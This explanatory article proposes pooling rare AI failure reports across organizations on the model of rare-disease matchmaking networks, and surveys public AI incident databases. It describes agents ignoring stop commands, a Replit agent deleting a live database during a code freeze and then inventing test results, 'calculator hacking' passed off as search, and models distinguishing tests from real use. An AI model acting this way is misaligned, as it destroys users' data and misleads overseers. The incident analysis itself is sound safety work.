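# Matching Rare AI Failures Across Organizations, on the Model of Rare Disease Networks

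## Why one organization can miss a rare AI failure

A rare AI failure is an unwanted behavior that an AI model shows too rarely for a single organization to recognize a pattern. An engineer who sees one case usually cannot tell whether it indicates a defect in the model, a bug in the surrounding software, or nothing in particular. Another company may have seen the same behavior a month earlier and closed the ticket as a one-off.

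Doctors who treat rare diseases have a similar problem. A clinic may see only one child with an unexplained condition, so geneticists have linked their databases into networks that let the clinic search for a second patient elsewhere. Whether the organizations that build, run and test AI models could find each other's cases in the same way depends largely on who can observe a failure and how often one organization will see the same failure twice.

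### Developers, deployers, incidents and near misses

A *developer* trains a model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are developers. A *deployer* runs a model in a product or in its own work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. Many companies are both.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though definitions vary between databases and laws. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counts injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect reports of both accidents and near misses, as Ezell and colleagues point out, and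 investigators search them for common causes.

An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) might, very rarely, keep working after its user has told it to stop. If it deletes a customer's records, that is an incident, and if the user cuts its connection in time, that is a near miss. If it only finishes a report that nobody wanted any more, there is no harm and hardly any danger, but the failure is the same, and an engineer looking for the cause would want to know about it just as much.

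### How a second patient turns a suspicion into a diagnosis

US rules call a disease rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country; the European threshold is 1 person in 2,000. *International Cooperation to Enable the Diagnosis of All Rare Genetic Diseases* (Boycott, Rath and colleagues, 2017) estimates that there are well over 7,000 rare genetic diseases and that about half of patients in a general genetics clinic get a molecular diagnosis. Some of those who remain undiagnosed may share their condition with only a few people in the world.

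Reading such a patient's DNA often doesn't identify the cause, because everyone carries variants in most of their genes. The laboratory may find one gene that looks damaged and could plausibly explain the symptoms. Geneticists call it a candidate gene, because the damage may have nothing to do with the illness. If an unrelated patient has overlapping symptoms and damage in the same gene, coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation. According to *The Matchmaker Exchange* (Philippakis, Azzariti and colleagues, 2015), which describes a network of databases built to find such matches, one match may be enough to implicate the gene and give the patient a diagnosis. The shared gene matters as much as the shared symptoms, because a symptom such as seizures is too common to be a lead by itself.

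### Who sees what

A developer can see more conversations than any other party. If a behavior occurs once at a bank and once at a law firm, both conversations may pass through the same developer's servers. But the developer's staff can compare only the conversations that it hosts, keeps and lets them read, and each of those conditions excludes some.

Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company instead of its developer. Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models from several developers, gives those developers no access to prompts or service logs, according to AWS's *Security* documentation. For Anthropic's most capable models, however, the company's *Covered Models* page sets a default of at least 30 days' retention for prompts and outputs on every platform, including Bedrock. In November 2026, the page listed Claude Fable 5.2 among these models. Older Claude models keep the customer's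 existing settings.

Records of model use are also incomplete. For software that calls its models directly, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI promises to keep neither prompts nor responses after it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) renewed that promise in August, but also acknowledged that some serious risks become visible only across many interactions.

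Anthropic and OpenAI are both building systems that watch for misuse without showing their own staff the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which a customer can keep the monitoring logs in its own cloud account, automated systems scan them, and the customer receives the alerts. OpenAI is testing a version in which it learns the type of a suspected problem but sees none of the content. These systems suit known dangers, such as stolen credentials or work on cyberweapons, but they are much less useful for a behavior that nobody has written a detector for, because no one at the developer reads the transcript in which it occurs.

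Even researchers inside a developer may study only part of its traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, all from users who allow the company to use their data to improve models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex. A failure that occurs only when an agent edits a company's files would have been unlikely to appear in that sample.

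A deployer sees only its own traffic, but it can trace what happened before and after a failure, such as which tool had crashed a minute earlier, which file the agent deleted and what the customer complained about. These details help identify causes. Ezell and colleagues trace agent incidents to flaws in the system (in its training data, for example), to its circumstances (such as a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions) and to the agent's own errors in understanding or acting. The developer holds the training records, but often only the deployer knows the circumstances, so neither may be able to explain a single case alone.

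Outside evaluators, who test models on behalf of developers, governments or the public, generally cannot see real use. OpenAI's alignment team writes that the most informative evidence about frontier models often stays with the labs that built them, because user conversations are private. Evaluators see how models behave in tests, and a model can often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It classed as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional evaluation and 5.4% of the real conversations. An evaluator's advantage is that it may run several developers' models through the same setup and notice what recurs.

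Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Someone who runs one of these models on private hardware may be the only person who sees its failures, because the developer receives no logs unless the user sends them.

### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose the agent that ignores a stop command does so once per 10 million uses, and an organization uses it 5 million times in a year. The organization should expect half a case. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, gives the chance of each possible count: if the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k events is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. Taking away the chances of zero and of one leaves

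P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ).

For λ = 0.5, the chance of seeing at least two cases is 9%. The organization has a 61% chance of seeing no cases and a 30% chance of seeing exactly one, like the clinic with one patient. If five such organizations pool their cases, they can expect 2.5 failures across 25 million uses and have a 71% chance of seeing at least two.

Some of that improvement would happen without pooling, because there is already a 38% chance that at least one of five separate organizations will see a pair by itself. The difference between this and the pooled chance, about a third, is the chance that a pair exists only across organizations, where nobody will find it unless they compare cases.

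The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of uses. The expected number of pairs is λ²/2, so five times the traffic produces 25 times as many pairs, about 3.1 in the pool compared with 0.125 in a single organization. Philippakis and colleagues use the birthday paradox to describe the same effect among patient records. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday because 23 people form 253 pairs.

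An organization that has seen no cases of a failure can only put an upper limit on its rate. If the failure rate is p per use, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3. So after n uses without a failure, the organization can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 5 million such uses, the upper limit is 6 failures per 10 million uses, six times the rate in the example. After 25 million, it is 1.2 per 10 million.

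### Cases that nobody notices

These calculations count every occurrence, but an occurrence is useful only if somebody notices it. Users retry without reporting the failure, and transcripts go unread. If an organization notices any given occurrence with probability q, it notices both halves of a pair with probability q². At an illustrative q of 10%, it would miss at least one half of 99 pairs in 100. In the Poisson formula, qλ replaces λ.

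| | One organization | Five pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 5 million | 25 million |
| Expected failures | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least two failures | 9% | 71% |
| Expected failures noticed, at q = 10% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chance of noticing at least two | 0.1% | 2.6% |

The pooled chance still falls sharply, but by less than a factor of 100, because the pool often contains several pairs and any one of them is enough. To get back to 71% through more uses alone, the five organizations would need 250 million uses.

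A better remedy is to require only one alert observer. In *two-sided matching*, both organizations have already flagged and submitted their cases, so q² applies in full. In *one-sided matching*, one organization describes its case and the others search their raw records for it. If those searches never missed anything, the five organizations would have about a 20% chance of finding a pair at the same q, compared with 2.6% under two-sided matching. Reviews of old records do find cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out of a review of the company's own test transcripts, and it urged other labs to do the same. But this works only if the records still exist. Under 30-day retention, an organization with 5 million uses a year holds records of only about 410,000 at any moment, and its logs will never contain both a failure from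 March and one from October.

Automated audits may need far more than two examples. When Williams and colleagues planned a search for new kinds of misbehavior in roughly 700,000 real conversations, they assumed that their procedure would reliably catch a new type only if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for chance, they could rule out only new types that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. In the pooled example, where 2.5 failures are expected, the chance of ten or more is about 3 in 10,000.

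### When organizations share a model or a test environment

The figures assume that failures occur independently and that every organization's uses carry the same risk. Neither assumption holds very well in practice.

The pooled figure stays at 71% even if risk differs between organizations, as long as the expected total is still 2.5, because independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count whatever their separate means. But the benefit of pooling does change. If the failure requires a tool that only one of the five organizations uses, all 2.5 expected cases are at that organization, and pooling with the other four adds nothing.

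Small changes in wording can also make a failure far more or less likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the models, and found that the probability of a harmful answer could shift by several orders of magnitude. One request to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, had about a 1.3 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful answer as first written, and a 28% chance in the worst of 25 rewordings. Two deployers whose customers phrase requests differently may therefore have very different odds of seeing the same failure.

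A harder problem is that five deployers of one model are not independent observers. A faulty update reaches all of them at once, so the failures it causes come in clusters. If the 2.5 expected cases arrive in bursts of five, the chance of at least two cases is the chance of at least one burst, which is 39% rather than the 71% for independent cases. A burst that hits several companies in the same week should be fairly easy to spot, though.

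A shared test environment can produce the same clustering across different models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular, which runs security tests on AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular says the breaches were one issue. The companies disclosed them separately, Google last. Anyone who counted the four disclosures as independent findings would have overestimated the evidence about the models and might have overlooked what the tests had in common. Irregular was in the best position to connect the cases because it could see all four. A matching network should aim to catch such connections, but a match of this kind does not show that the models share a defect.

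### Forecasting rare behaviors from small samples

If a developer could calculate how often a failure will occur, it would have less need to wait for a second case. Several research groups have worked on calculating this since 2025, with some success.

A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that it produces a given behavior. The researchers estimate p for between a hundred and a thousand queries, keep the ten highest values, and convert each into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies under fairly general conditions that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ will fall along a straight line once ψ is large enough. The researchers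 fit that line to their ten points and extend it to estimate the highest p among many more queries.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but a developer may still be able to tell whether a failure will turn up in the first week or the first decade. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that the test queries resembled the later ones. Each forecast also relied on only ten data points, which makes it sensitive to luck in the original sample.

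Much of the effort goes into measuring p when it is tiny. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the altered one. For a given query, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They need the model's weights to do this, so a deployer that rents access to a closed model can't use their method.

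*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model responds in extreme ways, using only prompts and the model's responses. The system generates artificial prompts, keeps the ones that produce the most extreme responses, varies those, and repeats. It then multiplies the probabilities from each step. If a tenth of prompts pass one severity threshold and a tenth of those pass the next, the probability of reaching the higher threshold is 1 in 100. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model produces far too much output. These probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

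OpenAI's approach comes closest to real use. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations, cut them off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, on a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. By the Poisson formula, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has just under a 10% chance of appearing at all in a simulation of a million conversations.

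These methods also require someone to specify the behavior to look for. Jones and colleagues need a test for whether each output shows the behavior, Angell and colleagues use another model as the judge, and Eshra and colleagues need a severity score. OpenAI's simulation is a partial exception, since an automated audit of the simulated replies can look for new kinds of misbehavior and would have found calculator hacking before release. But that is only one success, and calculator hacking was thousands of times more common than the failure in the example. Forecasting anything much rarer has to start from a description of the behavior, which may have to come from the one organization that happened to see it.

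## How rare disease networks find a second patient

A clinic with one unexplained patient also has to start from a description that only it can supply. For decades, doctors shared such descriptions with colleagues by telephone, at conferences or in published case reports, hoping somebody would recognize them. In the Broad Institute's *Patients with rare disease meet their matches*, the researcher Anne O'Donnell-Luria calls asking around very inefficient and biased toward people with good connections.

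Databases that compare cases automatically improved the odds of finding a second patient, but they could not match a patient in one database with a patient in another. The International Rare Diseases Research Consortium (IRDiRC) and the Clinical Genome Resource called a meeting in October 2013 to address this problem, according to IRDiRC's *Matchmaker Exchange*. The resulting network, Matchmaker Exchange, opened in 2015 with three databases: PhenomeCentral in Canada, GeneMatcher in the United States and DECIPHER in the United Kingdom. Each connected database is called a *node*.

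### Why the records stay where they are

The founders could have copied every record into one central database, as the US National Center for Biotechnology Information does with its archive of genetic studies. A single owner could then have analyzed the data easily. But Philippakis and colleagues point out that this owner would also have carried everyone's privacy and security duties, and that some regulations prohibit patient data from leaving a region. Copies also go out of date. If a child recorded with delayed speech develops seizures two years later, the clinic will add them to its own record but perhaps not to a copy abroad.

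The founders of Matchmaker Exchange chose a *federated network*, in which each database, or node, keeps its own data and answers queries from the others. A clinic joins whichever node suits its cases and its local law. The nodes fund the project themselves, according to Matchmaker Exchange.

The drawback is that the network has no single entry point, and nobody can see all of it. Operators connect nodes pair by pair, and most services issue their own access tokens. A new node needs only two connections to join, but connecting every pair among n nodes takes n(n − 1)/2 connections, or 28 for eight nodes. *DECIPHER* (Foreman, Brent and colleagues, 2022) lists connections to five other databases in a year when the network had eight databases with patient records, including DECIPHER itself. A DECIPHER user's query therefore missed two of them.

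### What a node stores and what a query contains

According to GeneMatcher's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a submission needs only a gene, a position in the genome, a catalog number for a disease, or a clinical feature. DECIPHER holds fuller records, with growth measurements, developmental milestones, and features that doctors looked for but did not find. In 2022 it openly shared about 40,000 records with some 172,000 feature terms, a little over four per patient. PhenomeCentral also takes detailed features. Its users can upload all the variants from a patient's exome (the roughly 2% of the genome that codes for proteins) and have software suggest candidate genes.

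DECIPHER and PhenomeCentral both record patients' features using the Human Phenotype Ontology, or HPO. A *phenotype* is the set of a patient's observable features, and an *ontology* is a controlled vocabulary whose terms are arranged from general to specific. One doctor may say "fits" and another "convulsions", but both enter the HPO code for seizure, which a computer can then group under the broader term for abnormalities of the nervous system.

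The nodes exchange cases through a common programming interface with a fixed format for queries and replies. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which develops standards for sharing genomic data, publishes the format, and its *Matchmaker Exchange API* describes it as "a shared language". Every query takes the form of a patient record. To find a patient with damage in the gene CASQ2, for example, a user has to submit a patient with that damage and ask who has a similar one, instead of asking about the gene directly. Each receiving node applies its own definition of "similar", so its operators can improve how they score matches without renegotiating the format.

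Suppose a doctor treats a four-year-old with seizures and poor coordination, and a laboratory finds damage in a gene that nobody has yet linked to a disease. The doctor's query might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| id | case-0417 | Lets the doctor's node find the record again without giving a name |
| contact | Dr. A. Moreau, with an email address | Gives the other clinic someone to write to |
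| features | HP:0001250 (seizure), HP:0001251 (ataxia) | Describes the phenotype |
| genomicFeatures | GENE-X | Names the candidate gene |

Clinical Genomics' *Server endpoints*, the documentation for a Swedish node called PatientMatcher, gives an example query with only the same four fields. A query must include a case number, a contact and at least one gene or feature. The doctor can add the child's sex, the age at onset, the pattern of inheritance and the type of genetic damage, all of which help the receiving node rank its results.

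### One query from start to finish

The doctor first enters the child's case in a node's database and flags the gene as a candidate. The network's rules require users to add a case before they search, so that others can find it too.

PatientMatcher searches the other databases whenever a user adds or updates a patient, while GeneMatcher lets the user choose when and where to search. Each receiving node then compares the query with its own records and returns the closest matches, best first. PhenomeCentral returns ten, according to Matchmaker Exchange's published list of services. DECIPHER returns up to 20, and PatientMatcher returns up to five unless its operators change the setting.

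A receiving node may keep the query only for audits, statistics and follow-up on discoveries. It may not add the child's record to its own database to compare with later patients. If the second patient turns up later, that patient's clinic has to send its own query, which will find the first record at the node that stores it. The Broad Institute describes a girl whose record had no match for a year. It then matched the record of a patient overseas, who was only the second person diagnosed with the disorder.

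*One-Sided Matching Portal (OSMP)* explains that because this matching is two-sided, a search by gene misses any patient whose laboratory overlooked the gene, even though the damage is in the raw sequence data.

The network's job ends once two doctors have each other's addresses. GeneMatcher describes a shared gene as "just the first step", because the patients may still differ in their clinical features or pattern of inheritance. The doctors check this themselves, usually by email.

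The parents of a boy from New York published his medical history and genetic variants on a website in the hope of finding another family, but nobody replied. In 2020 he matched with patients who had variants in the gene PI4KA and were being studied by a researcher near Barcelona. Confirming a match can take months. The boy's symptoms differed slightly from those of the other patients, so the Broad team told his parents that the match was tentative and asked permission to share more of his history. The researchers considered the diagnosis confirmed only after doctors at the US National Institutes of Health had examined him for a week and the Barcelona laboratory had tested his skin cells.

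### Who may join and who learns of a match

The nodes differ most in who can join and who is notified of a match. The third column below covers matches found by a query from another node.

| Node | Who may enter cases | Who learns of the match |
|---|---|---|
| GeneMatcher | Researchers, clinicians, patients and families | Both sides, by simultaneous email |
| DECIPHER | Academic clinical centers | The sender of the query, who may then ask to contact the clinician |
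| PhenomeCentral | Clinicians and scientists, after a manual check | The sender at once; the record's owner on next looking at the record |
| MyGene2 | Clinicians, researchers and families | Both sides, though the record's owner can switch emails off |

DECIPHER has the strictest admission rules of the four. A center must belong to both a hospital and a university genetics department, and a senior clinician there approves each colleague who wants access. Families can use GeneMatcher and MyGene2 directly, but the network's rules exclude their entries from queries between nodes, so a parent who wants to search the other databases has to find a doctor willing to submit the case.

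In 2015 the founders required every service to be able to notify both parties, with names and contact details. Current practice is looser. DECIPHER does not alert its own users when an outside query finds their patient, because its team expects anyone with a good match to get in touch. When a stranger gets in touch, staff check that the request looks genuine before forwarding it to the clinician. They forwarded more than 2,900 such requests between January 2018 and early 2022.

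Nobody can browse GeneMatcher's database, so users learn what it holds only when a match triggers an email to both sides. DECIPHER shows its open records to any visitor, with the patients' consent, but if a visitor finds a match and decides not to write to the other clinic, that clinic never hears about it.

The number of potential matches may partly explain why DECIPHER doesn't send an alert for each one. Foreman and colleagues report that from 2020 to early 2022, DECIPHER received more than 55,000 match requests from other nodes and returned details of more than 255,000 potential matches. Sending an alert for each would have meant about six per open record, many of them for weak resemblances. DECIPHER's own users sent only about 1,500 requests in the same period.

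### Which cases stay out

MyGene2 keeps solved cases out of the network to reduce noise. Submitters answer a few questions about each patient, and MyGene2 withholds the record if a known gene explains a known set of symptoms. It shares records that involve a new gene, or a known gene with unexpected symptoms. PatientMatcher has a similar policy, and its collaborators review every case by hand before submission.

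Duplicate records can do more damage than solved cases. If a laboratory and a family both enter the same child, the two records will match perfectly and look like two different patients. GeneMatcher therefore asks families to check whether a doctor or laboratory has already submitted the case. The network discourages clinics from depositing a case in several nodes, and DECIPHER asks submitters to cite any publication about a patient so that readers do not count the same person twice.

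Someone also has to decide which genes to flag, because a node that matched on any variant would return nearly every patient it held. *Considerations for reporting variants in novel candidate genes* (Chong, Berger and colleagues, 2024) proposes criteria for laboratories. Under one of them, a gene qualifies if the patient has a damaging variant in it that neither parent carries and such variants are rare in the general population. Of the links between genes and diseases that other scientists reported in 2021 and 2022, 95% met at least one criterion. This suggests the criteria would miss few real discoveries, but it does not show how many harmless genes would also meet them.

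Many testing laboratories have shared no candidate genes, partly because they lacked the time, money or guidance. Some may plan to reanalyze old cases once another group publishes a new disease gene. But that group needs matches too, and Chong and colleagues warn that if laboratories never share their candidates, some links between genes and diseases may never be discovered.

### Nine patients in five families

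A GA4GH account describes the case of a baby in the Netherlands who was born three weeks early with short, flattened bones in her upper body. Her kidneys began to fail, she needed more and more oxygen, and she died within seven weeks. Sequencing left researchers with two candidate genes and no way to choose between them. When they entered the genes in GeneMatcher, they immediately received an email with the contact details of a group in Germany. Machteld Oud, then a PhD student at Radboud University Medical Center, said it was clear as soon as the two groups spoke that EXTL3 was the gene responsible.

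Meanwhile Care4Rare, a Canadian research program, was studying a twelve-year-old girl with much milder symptoms. Its researchers had also settled on EXTL3 as the most likely cause, but they had entered her case in PhenomeCentral, where a search would not have found the Dutch or German patients. Taila Hartley, the program's director of operations, sent the case to the other nodes. The query connected Hartley with both groups through GeneMatcher, and with two more in Portugal and the United Kingdom. Together, the researchers had nine patients in five families.

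A doctor going by symptoms alone might never have compared a baby who died at seven weeks with a girl of twelve. The researchers had a reason to compare them because both had mutations in the same gene, and they could then see how widely the disease varies. *Specific functions of Exostosin-like 3 (EXTL3) gene products*, which reviews the gene's biology, lists four mutations from the study. The patients had various skeletal and neurodevelopmental problems, and some completely lacked T cells, which the immune system needs to fight infection.

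After the researchers published the link, a doctor who found damage in EXTL3 could look up the disease without waiting for a match. *An ultra-rare case of immunoskeletal dysplasia with neurodevelopmental abnormalities* (Bajaj, Satoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes the 15th known case.

### From three databases to eleven

By 2022 the network gave access to more than 120,000 cases from over 12,000 contributors in 98 countries. The cases involved more than 13,520 genes, about 68% of all protein-coding genes. They had contributed to well over 500 publications.

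In 2026 Matchmaker Exchange lists eleven connected services, nine of which hold patient records. The nine are GeneMatcher, DECIPHER, PhenomeCentral, MyGene2, PatientMatcher, Japan's IRUD, Europe's RD-Connect and two installations of a program called seqr, one at the Broad Institute and one at Boston Children's Hospital. The other two are the Monarch Initiative, which compares a patient's features with those of known diseases and laboratory organisms, and ModelMatcher, which puts doctors in touch with scientists who study a gene in humans or other species. So a doctor who finds no second patient may still find a laboratory that can test what the gene does.

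The number of patient databases has hardly changed since 2022, but clinics and research programs continue to share cases. In its *Quarterly Report Summer 2026* (2026), one contributor, the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network, reports 2,584 records shared through the exchange.

Chance matches also become more common as the network grows. If each of 120,000 cases listed one gene at random out of about 20,000, a new patient's gene would match six of them by chance, on average. Real candidate genes are not picked at random, but the founders expected this sort of problem. Philippakis and colleagues wrote in 2015 that users of a small network might prefer loose matching to avoid missing anything, and that the algorithms would have to become more selective as the databases filled up.

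### What an AI network would have to copy or replace

The gene is the hardest part of rare disease matching to replace when comparing AI failures. Laboratories everywhere use the same gene names and can read a gene without knowing the symptoms, so two clinics can compare a clue that doesn't depend on what either doctor noticed. Two companies whose agents ignored a stop command might both be using the same model, but so would thousands of other customers. They would need to find a more specific match, such as the tool that crashed just before the failure. A network that compared only behavior might also miss failures that share a cause but look quite different, as the EXTL3 patients' symptoms did.

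Federation would be easier to copy, since companies already keep their own logs and are reluctant to hand them over. But a developer that ran a node would be searching for evidence of faults in its own product, while a hospital loses nothing when another clinic finds a similar patient in its database. The medical rules would also let the developer decide what counts as similar, so it could set the threshold so high that its node never returned a match. Matchmaker Exchange has new nodes test their matching on sample data before they join. An AI network could also keep sending nodes planted cases after they join to check that they find them, or it could have an independent body run the nodes.

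The same conflict of interest is a reason to prefer GeneMatcher's simultaneous emails, because a company can stay silent if it alone learns that another has seen the same failure.

Requiring users to deposit a case with every search would make it harder for a competitor to search the network for weaknesses. It would also exclude an evaluator who suspects a failure but has no example of it. Geneticists accept a similar restriction, since a biologist with a theory about a gene but no patient generally cannot query the exchange.

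Time is a bigger difficulty for AI. The boy with the PI4KA variants was still available for a week of tests after his match. By the time someone matches an AI failure to another, the developer may have withdrawn the model, and under 30-day retention the transcript will be gone unless somebody saved it. A case record would therefore have to preserve, from the start, whatever an investigator might need a year later.

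An AI network would also need a way to recognize failures that engineers already understand. MyGene2 can hold back solved cases because geneticists maintain catalogs of known links between genes and diseases. The nearest equivalents in AI are public incident databases, whose editors mostly aim to record harm rather than causes.

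## What public AI incident databases record and leave out

The best known of these databases is the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes it as a catalog meant to make similar incidents less likely. The AIID contained a little over 750 incidents in 2024 and almost twice as many by mid-2026. An engineer who has just seen an agent do something they can't explain could reasonably start by searching it.

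The search will find a second case only if somebody made it public and the editors accepted it. Even then, the record must have enough detail for the engineer to compare the two cases.

### Six databases and what they collect

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Human editors write each record, usually as one paragraph of about 500 characters. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors pass on articles they happen to read.

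The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects its cases from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then pick out the events that involve harm or a danger of harm, and write the titles, summaries and labels. The OECD calls an event an incident if it caused harm and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm.

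AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, has the broadest scope. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, it started in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk. It still collects public controversies as well as incidents.

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, catalogs weaknesses in AI systems. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website, none newer than 2023, and 10 reports of concrete cases. The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels the AIID's incidents by type of risk, apparent cause and severity, and adds no cases of its own.

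The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), the newest of the six, covers AI agents and autonomous machines such as self-driving cars. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They declare a conflict of interest because they work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents.

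| Database and who runs it | What it collects | Sources | One record covers | Main fields | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID (Responsible AI Collaborative) | Alleged harms and near harms involving AI | Articles, filings and posts that contributors send in | One event or connected episode | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) |
| AIM (OECD) | Events that caused harm or plausibly could | News, gathered automatically | One event | Summary, type of harm, severity, industry, country, people affected | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |
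| AIAAIC Repository (AIAAIC) | Incidents and controversies | Public sources and submissions | One incident or controversy | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance | More than 1,000 (older figure) |
| AVID (AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance) | Weaknesses in AI systems | Contributors' submissions | One vulnerability, or one report | Description, affected model, type of risk, stage of development | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports |
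| MIT AI Incident Tracker (MIT FutureTech) | The AIID's incidents, with new labels | The AIID | One AIID incident | Type of risk, human or AI cause, timing, intent, severity | 1,366 incidents (March 2026) |
| AIR (researchers at Anaconda) | Public disclosures involving agents | Incident databases, security advisories, research, press and court records | One event, campaign or vulnerability | Type of system, autonomy, trigger, who acted, safeguards, harm | 487 records (September 2026) |

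The AIAAIC total comes from an older text in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, and the repository has probably grown since.

### Several articles about one event

All of these databases have to handle multiple reports of the same incident. When an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, several news sites covered it, and the AIID files five of their articles under one incident number. If the customer had sued a year later, the editors would have added the lawsuit to the same record. The OECD's software groups articles by event and compares each new event with earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates after a curator reviewed every proposed link.

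This work determines whether two accounts describe the same event. A matching network would need to determine whether two different events have the same cause, and the clues most useful for the first task help little with the second. Articles about one event usually agree on the date, the company and the damage, but two deployers with the same underlying failure may share none of these. An editor who compared their names and dates would rightly keep the records separate and would have no reason to look for a common cause.

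The AIID's editors have one category that comes close to a match, the *variant*, for a new event that involves the same AI system as an earlier incident and has substantially similar causes and harm. A variant doesn't need to have appeared in the news, so a company could in principle add a case that only its own staff had seen.

But to call one event a variant of another, the editors must already have a good idea of what caused both, and an organization looking for a match usually doesn't know the cause of either. If the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the two records as "related", and they warn against reading that link as proof of a common cause. Requiring similar harm would also exclude many real matches. If an agent ignores a stop command at two companies, but deletes a customer's files at one and only wastes an hour of computing time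 at the other, the second event is unlikely to qualify as a variant of the first.

Other groupings are even broader. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health. The MIT tracker's cause labels record only whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the incident happened before or after deployment, and whether it was intentional. For the Replit deletion, the labels are AI, after deployment and unintentional, which would fit many software failures.

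### Looking up a deleted database

The Replit deletion is a good test case because it is well documented and other coding agents have done similar things. If a second company's agent deleted a live database, its engineers might want to know whether the two failures were related. To find out, they would need to know which model and version was running, which tools and permissions it had, what happened immediately beforehand, and what the logs contain.

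The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes to the live system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records that the agent had received repeated instructions to change nothing, and that it reportedly invented test results afterwards. It identifies the software as Replit's agent and an "LLM-integrated code assistant" but doesn't name the underlying model. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the same incident in two sentences and doesn't name the model either.

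Both summaries also omit what triggered the deletion. According to the agent's own explanation, reported in Fortune (2025), it ran the commands after its database queries returned no results. For an engineer this is the most useful detail in the coverage, because another company could search for deletions that follow empty query results. The evidence is weak, though, because the same agent reportedly gave Lemkin false information about whether the data could be restored.

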